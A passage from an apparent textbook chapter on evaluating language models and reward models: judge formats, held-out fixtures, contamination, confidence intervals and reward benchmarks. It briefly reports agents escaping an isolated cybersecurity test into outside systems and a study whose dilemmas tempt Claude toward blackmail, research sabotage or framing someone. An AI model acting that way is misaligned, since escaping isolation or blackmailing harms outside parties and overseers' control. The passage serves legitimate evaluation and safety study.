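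Every model did better when it saw both answers. GPT-4.1 inferred the right preference, including ties, for 41.7% of pairs when it scored the answers separately and 59.2% when it scored them together. The other models gained about 10 to 18 percentage points. The individual scores also matched the human scores better. Showing the judge the other answer, ungraded, helped more than showing it three graded examples with each single answer. A detailed scoring guide improved separate scoring by about four points on average, on a measure that weights all five score levels equally, but joint scoring by only about one point. This may be because the second answer, like the guide, gives the judge a standard to measure against, so the guide adds less.

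The human raters in MENLO had also seen both answers, so the test favours judges that see both. Whitehouse and colleagues didn't change the answers' style to mislead the judges. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Tripathi and colleagues. Seeing a second answer can make a judge's scores more accurate, even if having to pick a winner makes the judge easier to distract.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested separate scoring and direct comparison on ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench and misleading pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial. In each misleading pair, one answer looks impressive but doesn't do what the user asked. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

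| Judge | Ordinary pairs, separate scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison | Misleading pairs, separate scores | Misleading pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparison was better for ordinary answers and worse for misleading ones, though the difference on misleading answers almost disappeared for GPT-4o, the strongest judge. A fifth model, Llama-3.1-8B, did better with separate scores on both tests. Part of the contrast may come from how ties were handled. The judges gave whole-number scores on the ordinary pairs, which often tie, while on the misleading pairs the team weighted each possible score by its probability, which gives fractions and almost no ties.

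A judge comparing two answers can correctly describe the weakness of the worse one and still prefer it. Jeong and colleagues found this in 64 of the 100 explanations they read for wrong verdicts on misleading pairs. Their remedy, PrePair, has the judge critique each answer without seeing the other, then compare the two using both critiques. On misleading pairs, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 48.6% to 70.8%. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by about three points and GPT-4o's didn't change.

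In the shop example, Answer B is the kind of misleading answer that PrePair is meant to catch. A judge that compares B with the curt Answer A might identify the false promise and still choose B because it is friendlier. Critiquing B separately against the return rule makes this mistake less likely.

### Combining ratings with comparisons

Comparisons order answers more reliably and ratings show how good they are, so several recent methods use both. Zhao and colleagues did this with their paintings. They selected some paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, to serve as anchors. They then estimated a quality $q$ for every painting from the comparisons, pulling the anchors towards their agreed ratings, and converted the result to the 1–5 scale:

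$$\hat{s}=1+4\,\sigma(aq+b)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the anchors. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, a painting with a quality of 0 gets a 3 and one with a quality of 1.1 gets a 4. The function increases with $q$ when $a$ is positive, so this last step sets the scale without changing the order.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the qualities with two statistical methods, and the final scores had a correlation of 0.994. Without the anchors, the average difference between the two sets of scores rose from 0.16 to 0.28 points. The shop could use the same approach to set a pass mark. It would collect comparisons for most answers, have several people rate a few answers spread across the scale, and use those ratings to interpret the comparison scores.

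Another way to save effort is to decide during labelling which kind of judgement to request next. In October 2026, Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, published a method for finding the best $k$ items in a large pool on a limited budget. The items might be language models, job applicants or, for the shop, 40 drafts of a standard refusal. Evaluators give thumbs up or down to one item, or choose between two. If item $i$ has an unknown quality $\theta_i$, the probabilities are

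$$P(\text{thumbs up for } i)=\Phi\big(\beta_0(\theta_i-\theta_0)\big),\qquad P(i\succ j)=\Phi\big(\beta_1(\theta_i-\theta_j)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability much as the sigmoid does. The parameters $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ measure how precise each kind of judgement is. A rating is thus a comparison with a fixed threshold, $\theta_0$.

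The formulas show when ratings and comparisons are each useful. In the paper's simulations, $\beta_0$ is 0.316, $\beta_1$ is 0.439 and the threshold is 0. A draft with a quality of 4 gets a thumbs up 90% of the time and one with a quality of −3 gets it 17% of the time, so a few ratings are enough to tell them apart. A draft with a quality of 3 gets a thumbs up 83% of the time, so it would take many ratings to tell it from the draft with a quality of 4. When these two are compared, the better one wins 67% of the time.

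After each judgement, the method updates its estimate of every item's quality and how uncertain that estimate is. It places a cutoff $q$ where it expects $k$ items to lie above it. In a simplified version, the expected cost of mistakes is

$$\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{E}\big[(q-\theta_i)^+\big]+\sum_{i\notin S}\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta_i-q)^+\big]$$

where $S$ is the current selection and $(z)^+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. A selected draft whose true quality is one point below the cutoff adds 1 to the cost, and so does an excluded draft one point above it. The method requests whichever rating or comparison should reduce this cost most for its price. The full version lets the cutoff move with the items' qualities. Otherwise, ratings would get credit for showing that all the drafts are better than expected, which doesn't help to choose among them. Near the end of the budget, the method switches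 to a rule that values only judgements that could change the selection at once.

In the simulations, a rating cost one unit and a comparison two or three, with a total budget of four units per item. These prices are plausible, since a GPT-3.5 comparison cost Bansal and colleagues about twice as much as a score. With 40 items, two places to fill and comparisons at three units, the method spent the first half of its budget mostly on ratings, first spread evenly and then concentrated on promising items. In the second half, it gradually shifted to comparisons, mainly between items near the cutoff.

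With ratings alone, the final selection lost 1.3 to 15.9 times as much quality as with the adaptive method. When each comparison cost two units, comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture. At three units, the loss grew by 57–167% with comparisons alone and by 43–88% with the mixture, which could replace some comparisons with ratings. A fixed plan that spent half the budget on ratings and half on comparisons did worse than the adaptive method in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%, and the other two differences were within the noise. But the fixed plan came close in some settings and is much easier to run.

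Goldberger and Rudi tested the method only on simulated evaluators. It is designed to pick the few best answers, but a reward model also has to recognise bad answers and rank the ones in between. A team that trained a reward model on these labels would have many judgements of the best answers and few comparisons among the rest.

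## Evaluating on inputs kept out of training

Setting aside part of a dataset often isn't enough to show how a model will respond to future customers. Even prompts kept out of training lose their value as a test if a team keeps using them to choose between models.

### What a fixture contains

A fixture should be exactly the same test next month as it is today, so the shop freezes everything the model will see, including the return rule and any earlier turns. It stores this with the scoring materials, a version number and a record of who may use the fixture. The day-9 fixture detects a model that refuses every refund. The shop also needs a fixture that detects a model that promises refunds it can't give. That test is harder if the customer applies some pressure.

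| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name and version | `late-refund-07`, version 2 |
| Frozen context | Return rule as of 1 March: opened headsets, 14 days |
| Frozen message | "I've had the headset for 23 days and opened it. Your colleague said on the phone you'd make an exception. Please confirm my refund." |
| Exact check | Fail if the assistant triggers a refund in the payment system |
| Rubric | Pass if the answer states the 14-day limit and promises nothing outside the rule |
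| Reference answer | "I can't confirm a refund, because we take back opened headsets for 14 days. I can ask a colleague to check what you were told." |
| Baseline answer | The stored answer of the model now in service |
| Runs | 60 answers, at the settings customers get |
| Permitted use | Final check before launch; no training, prompt writing or choosing between models |
| Access | Two named testers, who log every run |

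Few fixtures need all four scoring methods. An exact check is easy to run and gives an unambiguous result, but it works only for things a program can recognise. Searching for the word "refund" would not distinguish Answer B's false promise from Answer C's correct refusal, because both contain it. A rubric or a reference answer lets a judge assess the wording. Comparison with the baseline answer shows whether people would prefer the new model, but a model could win by being friendlier while making the same false promise.

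In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built a test of instruction-following for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that the best automatic evaluation method depended on the task. They collected human comparisons of answers from 16 models and checked which method agreed with people best on each of 11 kinds of task. Similarity to a human-written reference worked best for open questions and fact checking. An LLM judge did better on the other nine, and showing it the reference helped on seven of those. The combined method agreed with people 69.4% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (67%).

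A test that measures win rate also needs a sensible baseline. Ouyang and colleagues chose theirs because it was near the middle of the models they were testing in quality. Against a very weak baseline, a good model and an excellent one might both win 98% of the time.

The shop's fixture calls for 60 answers because the software draws each answer at random. If a model makes the false promise 5% of the time, a single answer has a 5% chance of showing the fault. Twenty answers have a 64% chance of showing it at least once, and 60 answers have a 95% chance.

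If the shop extends its limit to 30 days, the day-23 customer is entitled to a refund, and the old fixture would fail a model that gets this right. The shop would then need a version 3, whose scores wouldn't be comparable with those from earlier versions. Replacing the LLM judge would also require a new version.

### Splitting by customer, family, source and date

Random splitting leaves near-copies of test prompts in the training data. Suppose the shop's file contains families of ten prompts that differ only in a product name or a few words, and the shop reserves one prompt in ten at random for testing. A reserved prompt has no near-copy in the training file only if the other nine prompts in its family were also reserved, and the chance of that is one in a billion.

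Customers create families of similar prompts by sending many versions of one request. Ouyang and colleagues first removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept at most 200 from each customer. They then put all of a customer's remaining prompts in the same set (training, validation or test), so a model couldn't do better on the test by having learned that customer's template.

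If the same contractors label the training comparisons and judge the final test, a model may do well by matching their particular tastes. The InstructGPT team therefore hired a second group who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT's answers to the GPT-3 baselines at about the same rate as the training labellers did. Both groups came from the same suppliers, however, so the result is better evidence that other contractors would prefer InstructGPT than that customers would.

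The team also worried that its test prompts favoured the new models, because customers had written those prompts for early versions of InstructGPT. A second test on prompts written for the original GPT-3 gave broadly similar results.

Training on some of a benchmark's questions can raise scores on the rest, even when no questions are repeated. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the training half and by 6.5 points on the other half. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve. Those benchmarks were imperfect matches, and the model scored close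 to chance on one of them, but the results suggest that a random half of a benchmark is a poor test of general reasoning when the other half is in the training data.

The shop can reserve a whole family instead, such as every prompt in which a customer mentions a colleague's promise. Splitting by source works similarly. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports ensuring that no software task used for training came from the same code repository as a task in its three software benchmarks. Splitting by date means training on conversations up to June, say, and testing on July's. This resembles how the shop will use the model and can reveal problems with new products. But many of July's questions will be the same as June's, so the shop would still have to remove near-copies.

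Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort the ways in which a test can leak by the precaution that would stop them.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, even if reworded or translated | The day-23 fixture in a training file | Keep the item private and remove copies |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | A published case report used to write a medical question | Track sources, or write items that combine several |
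| Temporal | The outcome the item asks about | A "prediction" of a discovery that the training data already covers | Ask about events after the data ends |
| Distributional | Many items with the same pattern | A new word problem on a familiar template | Change names and numbers, and compare the scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | A fix that a coding agent finds in the project's version history | Isolate the test and read the transcripts |

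Keeping a test set private prevents only the direct type. Angulo and colleagues add that earlier exposure is a problem only if it lets a model reach the score without having the ability being tested. For instance, the shop's model should know the return rule, but it shouldn't have memorised the answer to the day-23 message.

### Finding overlapping text

Researchers usually look for direct leaks by searching for shared n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. Lambert and colleagues counted a token in a test prompt as matched if it belonged to an eight-token run that also appeared in a training prompt. They counted the test prompt as leaked if more than half its tokens matched the same training prompt. They compared only prompts, because developers often replace the answers in public datasets with new ones.

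Suppose the shop considers the fixture "I opened the headset and I don't like it. Can I still exchange it?" If we count words instead of tokens, the first 12 of its 14 words match the start of the day-20 question in the training file, so the rule flags it. "These headphones are out of the box and not for me. Is my money gone?" passes because it shares no run of eight words with the day-20 question, although the customer wants the same thing. The shop also has to leave the return rule out of the comparison, because every prompt contains it and a long return rule would make even a warranty question look like a copy.

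Lambert and colleagues treated a training dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of any test. They dropped every dataset that was contaminated with their final tests. When the overlap was with tests they used during development, they sometimes removed only the matching rows, which made up 11.3% of one mathematics dataset. They also tried comparing embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, but found it hard to distinguish a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject.

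*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes using similarity searches to find possible matches between training samples and benchmark questions, and an LLM judge to confirm them. The 20,671 samples removed were only about 0.09% of the data used after pretraining, but they matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. A small amount of contamination in the training data can therefore affect a much larger share of a test.

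Teams also need to test the search itself. The first version of the tool described in *Olmo 3* (2025) failed to remove one reading benchmark from the training data because of a preprocessing error, and it mishandled another whose items are short questions about a passage. In the expert-task study, the Nemotron team planted 28 training passages in benchmark items, and its search found all of them. The team also looked for a canary string, a unique code that a benchmark's makers include in their files so that copies are easy to find.

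These checks still miss most rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates", tasks whose solution would also solve a test item. They found at least one for every item in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and for 76% of the problems they checked from the programming site CodeForces. When they applied published cleaning methods to these duplicates, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Some duplicates are hard to avoid because MBPP includes common exercises, such as flattening a nested list, that any large collection of code will contain solutions to.

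### How much contamination raises scores

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how much a model's scores rose when its fine-tuning data included the test benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean samples, and 53.3% after fine-tuning on about 10,000 clean samples plus three copies of the benchmarks. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean samples, 80 times as many as in the first run, gave 61.2%, so the leak produced more than half the gain that came from the extra clean data.

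Reworded test items in the training data can also raise test scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items duplicate a test item in substance. When they mixed reworded MuSR items into training data at that rate, accuracy on other MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points.

In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported direct evidence that test items had leaked into public models that had not yet been fine-tuned. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if it was absent from the input and the model reproduced its whole question and reference answer. They also recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong.

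| Model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | Average score | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last on the adjusted score, which is deliberately harsh because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked items anyway. A low leak rate doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the test items, since it may have learned from items that it can't reproduce word for word.

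The same paper found signs of leaks in agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In 9 of 63 command-line tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned requirements that existed only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor did so in 1. One of these tasks asked for a harmony in the style of Bach without giving vocal ranges, and the model listed all four ranges that the hidden test checked. Such ranges are fairly standard in music teaching, so this example is weaker evidence than the rise from 1 task to 9.

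Agents can also find answers during a test. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into other companies' systems. Angulo and colleagues say it is disputed whether the break-in reached an answer key, but that the incident shows isolation can fail. They recommend recording for each run whether the model could have acquired answers, because a benchmark's makers can't guarantee how somebody else will run it.

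### The precision of a win rate

A win rate from a clean test is still only an estimate. If the prompts are independent and there are no ties, an observed win rate $\hat p$ on $n$ prompts has an approximate 95% interval of

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

| Prompts | 95% interval for a win rate of 55% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 45–65% |
| 400 | 50–60% |
| 1,600 | 53–57% |

A model that wins 55% of the time on 100 prompts could easily be worse than its opponent. With 400 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the same win rate only just excludes 50%. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many prompts.

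Related prompts contain less information than the formula assumes. Suppose the 400 prompts come from 40 customers who sent ten each, and results for any two prompts from the same customer have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, so the test is only as precise as one with 143 independent prompts, and the interval widens to 47–63%. Sampling more answers to one prompt helps the shop find a rare fault on that prompt but doesn't show how the model will handle other customers.

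The shop should measure the rate of serious errors separately. If it finds no false promises in answers to 100 independent prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

### More prompts or more judges

The interval doesn't account for a judge's biases. If an LLM judge gives one model an extra 0.3 points for its friendly tone, testing on more prompts narrows the interval but doesn't remove the extra points.

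Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this kind of disagreement with 350,000 judgements, mostly scores from 0 to 5 that nine LLM judges gave to answers from dozens of systems. The reliability of the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j}+\dfrac{\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{n_i n_j}}$$

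Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems, $\sigma_{si}^2$ measures how much their relative quality changes from prompt to prompt, $\sigma_{sj}^2$ measures how much judges disagree about the systems, and $\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2$ is the remaining noise. The numbers of prompts and judges are $n_i$ and $n_j$. Adding prompts shrinks every error term except $\sigma_{sj}^2/n_j$. With one judge, reliability can't exceed $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2)$, however many prompts the team uses. If the variance between systems is 0.08 and the judges' disagreement is 0.02, the limit is 0.8.

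On MT-Bench prompts, Anand's six current judges had a ceiling of 0.798, just below the conventional standard of 0.8. With three more judges on the panel, one of them deliberately weak, the ceiling was 0.600. On Arena-Hard prompts, the six judges had a ceiling of 0.918. In a matched comparison, reaching 0.8 with 30 prompts required 18 judges using Anand's general scale, but only 3 using MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers.

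Anand then had four judges compare systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 prompts. The ceiling for one judge rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval of 0.934 to 1.000. Only 11 systems had complete data, but even the low end of that interval is above the ceilings for scores on all three public benchmarks.

Comparison introduced a different bias, however. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer appeared first. If this effect is the same for two equally good models, the one shown first would win about 54.3% of the time. If a new model always appeared first and won 55% of comparisons, position alone could explain most of its lead over 50%. Evaluators should run every comparison in both orders and average the results.

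A highly reliable test can still miss small improvements. The systems' win rates in this experiment ranged from 10% to 87%, so most were easy to tell apart. With one judge and both orders, the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 10.1 points between two systems with 500 prompts, and 9.8 points with 805. By Anand's formula, this minimum would stay above 9 points with any number of prompts, because the judges still disagree a little. Of 53 win-rate improvements Anand collected from published papers, 37 were too small to detect by this standard, although the papers used other judges and opponents.

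Asking the same judge again doesn't solve the problem. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small LLM judges scored 300 answers three times each. They gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers, but their scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34. Repeated scores can also agree because they are copies. Anand found that the service connecting to the judges had at first returned stored copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeats.

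### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

A team can make a held-out test set unreliable without training on it, by using it to choose the best checkpoint. Suppose the team saves 20 checkpoints, versions of the model from different points in training, and each has a true win rate of 50% against the baseline. On 400 prompts, each measured win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring checkpoint is expected to score about 54.7%.

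| Checkpoints tested | Expected best score, 100 prompts | Expected best score, 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 52.9% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 56.3% |

If 20 checkpoints all have a true score of 50%, there is a 40% chance that at least one scores high enough on 400 prompts for the usual 95% confidence interval to exclude 50%. On a fresh set of prompts, the expected score of the highest-scoring checkpoint is still 50%.

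Real checkpoints from one training run tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts, so the inflation is usually smaller. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score is 53.3%. The risk remains when checkpoints are nearly equal. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes an open training recipe, scores on held-out tests levelled off within the first pass through the data. Later checkpoints differed only by noise, so choosing the one with the highest score would have meant choosing by chance.

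Test inputs kept out of training can still influence it indirectly. For example, a developer may read a model's failed answer and write a demonstration to correct it. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On* (2026) found a Nemotron training configuration that used a version of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench for validation, while the developers also reported results on similar LiveCodeBench tests. The paper doesn't show that this raised the reported scores, but a validation set can affect which checkpoint a team keeps. If the validation items have leaked into training, the team may end up with a worse model because it will favour checkpoints that have memorised those items.

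### A development set and a final set

The usual remedy is to use one set of test inputs freely during development and another only to check the finished model. The Tülu 3 team did this with whole benchmarks. Every skill except safety had at least one development benchmark and at least one "unseen" benchmark, and nobody looked at the unseen scores while making decisions about data and training. The team also designed the two sets separately so that they wouldn't share prompt formats.

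The table shows how scores changed between supervised fine-tuning and the final model. MATH and IFEval are development tests.

| Skill and model size | Development test | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 8B | MATH: 31.5 to 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics: 32.3 to 35.4 |
| Mathematics, 70B | MATH: 53.7 to 63.0 | DeepMind Mathematics: 49.7 to 49.8 |
| Instruction following, 8B | IFEval: 72.8 to 82.4 | IFEval-OOD: 17.6 to 24.3 |
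| Instruction following, 70B | IFEval: 82.1 to 83.2 | IFEval-OOD: 26.8 to 27.8 |
| Average of five skills, 8B | 64.9 to 68.8 | 29.9 to 32.4 |
| Average of five skills, 70B | 78.1 to 80.7 | 41.0 to 44.4 |

The average also improved on the unseen tests, so a large part of the progress was real. In mathematics, though, most of the gain didn't carry over. Lambert and colleagues think formatting was the main cause. Many MATH answers use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the models had learned to write in it even when DeepMind Mathematics called for plain text. This sometimes disrupted their reasoning and led to errors when a program extracted their answers.

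The low scores on IFEval-OOD could reflect overfitting, or its instructions may simply be harder. A separate experiment provides better evidence of overfitting. IFEval checks 25 kinds of instruction, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and IFEval-OOD checks 52 other kinds. The team had generated about 30,000 training examples of the kinds in IFEval. When they removed these examples, along with generated mathematics and coding data, the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score after fine-tuning fell from 72.8 to 53.6, while its IFEval-OOD score went from 17.6 to 18.0. The examples had evidently taught the model to follow the kinds of instruction in IFEval, with no sign of a more general skill.

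The shop could use its development fixtures every day and run the final set only on a model it intends to launch. If the model fails and the team retrains it in response, the final set has influenced development, so the shop should move the failed fixtures to the development set and write replacements before testing again. The log of runs records how often this has happened, which anyone reading the final score needs to know.

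### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also weaken a test by training on new examples that closely resemble it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this at Anthropic, using tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated dilemmas of the same type, in which the assistant always behaved well. The average rate of misconduct on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%.

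The test score suggested that the second dataset had almost solved the problem, but training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The team concluded that such training is risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much less common.

A dataset quite unlike the test worked better. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, whereas in the test the assistant itself has to act. The model did as well on the test after training on 3 million tokens of these conversations as it did after training on about 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas, and it did better in the audits. The team compared many datasets on the same tests, so choosing the best one may have inflated its test score, but the audits provide some independent support.

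The shop therefore needs fixtures that vary in how closely they resemble its training data. If it trains on late headset returns, the day-23 fixture shows whether the model has learned to refuse them under pressure. Other fixtures should involve promises that don't appear in the training data, such as a longer warranty, a guaranteed delivery date or a discount after the sale. If the model improves only on late returns, it has probably learned a narrow rule about headsets and may still make false promises elsewhere. The fixtures need to cover a wide enough range of behavior as well as stay secret, as OpenAI's launch tests for the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

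Training on cases similar to the test inputs is still reasonable when the fault is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of a specific jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training. If the shop's assistant makes false promises only about late headset returns, more demonstrations of those returns may be enough to fix it, and testing on the other fixtures can confirm that the fault was as narrow as it seemed.

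## Testing reward models on reserved comparisons

The shop's fixtures test the policy, but a reward model needs a test of its own, and for this the shop can reserve some of its comparisons. The reward model scores both answers in each reserved pair without access to the label. Its accuracy is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[r_\theta(x_i,y_{c,i})>r_\theta(x_i,y_{r,i})\big]$$

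The bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A reward model that scores Answer A at 1.2 and Answer B at 0.2 gets that pair right. If it gets 360 of 500 pairs right, its accuracy is 72%, and random guessing would give about 50%.

### Splits, noisy labels and later data

All the pairs from one prompt have to go in the same set, either training or test. Suppose a labeller ranked Answer C over A and A over B. If a developer trains on those two pairs and tests on C over B, the reward model has already seen both answers, and the correct order follows from the training pairs. Longer rankings make this worse. If the developer ranks nine answers per prompt and reserves a tenth of the pairs at random, nearly every answer in the test set will also be in the training set. The developer should also base the confidence interval on the number of prompts, not pairs.

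Noisy test labels can hide improvement in a reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the models behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of answers. When the team tested a reward model against the label of one randomly chosen annotator, accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Unanimous pairs are easier, so the second test is better for detecting an improvement than for estimating accuracy on ordinary pairs.

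Accuracy also falls as conversations change. A reward model trained on Meta's data up to 23 September 2024 was right on 72.5% of test pairs from recorded conversations in that batch, but on only 57.2% of those from October. On October's pairs from live chats with annotators, it was right 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. Adding October's training data raised accuracy on the October pairs to 72.1% for recorded conversations and 64.4% for live chats.

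### RewardBench and its successors

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used public test of this kind. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. The launch post from the Allen Institute for AI divides them into Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The pairs include working and faulty code, and refusals of both dangerous and harmless requests.

In part of Chat Hard, the rejected answer responds to a slightly altered version of the prompt. This method sometimes produces a wrong label. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a question about 3D printing for which the rejected answer gives practical advice and the chosen one is filler. A reward model that scores the better answer higher loses a point on this question.

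*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. Most items have one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest. Random guessing on these items would be right 25% of the time. The table shows results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the highest average in the paper.

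| Domain | Prompts | How the team established which answers were correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics, then a manual check | 96.7% |
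| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Written by hand, with several correct answers | 81.2% |
| Average | | | 84.1% |

Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the first RewardBench. The format explains part of the drop. A reward model that scores a correct answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time would score it above three wrong answers only 73% of the time, if its errors were independent.

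The Ties domain also tests the size of the gaps between scores. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6 and "brown" 3.0. Both correct answers beat the wrong one, and the gap between "green" and "brown" (1.6) is larger than the gap between "red" and "green" (0.4). If "red" got 9.0 instead, the order would still be right, but the model would lose part of the score because the gap between the correct answers would grow to 4.4. A policy trained on it would learn to prefer red to green more strongly than green to brown.

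In late 2026 researchers usually report several benchmarks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench, PPE and RMB. JudgeBench has 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively more correct. In RM-Bench, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains, each chosen and each rejected answer comes in three versions (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which gives nine pairings per prompt. In the hard pairings, the chosen answer is plainer than the rejected one.

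Some of these tests leave little room for improvement. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an earlier Skywork model got 88.9% of RM-Bench's easy pairings right but only 42.1% of the hard ones, while a later one, trained on 40 million comparisons, averages 96.0% and gets 93.5% of the hard pairings right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database with results for 188 models on RewardBench 2, does not class that benchmark as saturated. The benchmark's precise-instructions domain remains difficult. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (October 2026) reported a score of 55.0% there for a new rubric-based model, compared with 41.9% for the best rival in its experiments.

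A reward model can score well on general benchmarks and still fail to use a document in the prompt, such as the shop's return rule. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested this ability on ContextualJudgeBench, and most of the existing models it tested did only slightly better than chance. Many favoured shorter answers, and they often scored an attempted answer above a response admitting that the document didn't contain the information.

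Other benchmarks cover new kinds of output. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers mixed text and images, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports. *OSReward* (2026) tests how well 27 models judge whether an agent completed a task on a computer, so its labels are pass or fail instead of comparisons. The labels split 43 to 57, so a judge that always gave the more common verdict would be right 57% of the time. The benchmark therefore also reports the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, which would be 50% for that judge.

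### The Skywork overlap

In autumn 2024, a reward model from Skywork AI ranked first on RewardBench. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had trained it on about 80,000 comparisons from public sources, as they describe in *Skywork-Reward*. While they were writing the report, the RewardBench team told them that some of the training prompts also appeared in the benchmark.

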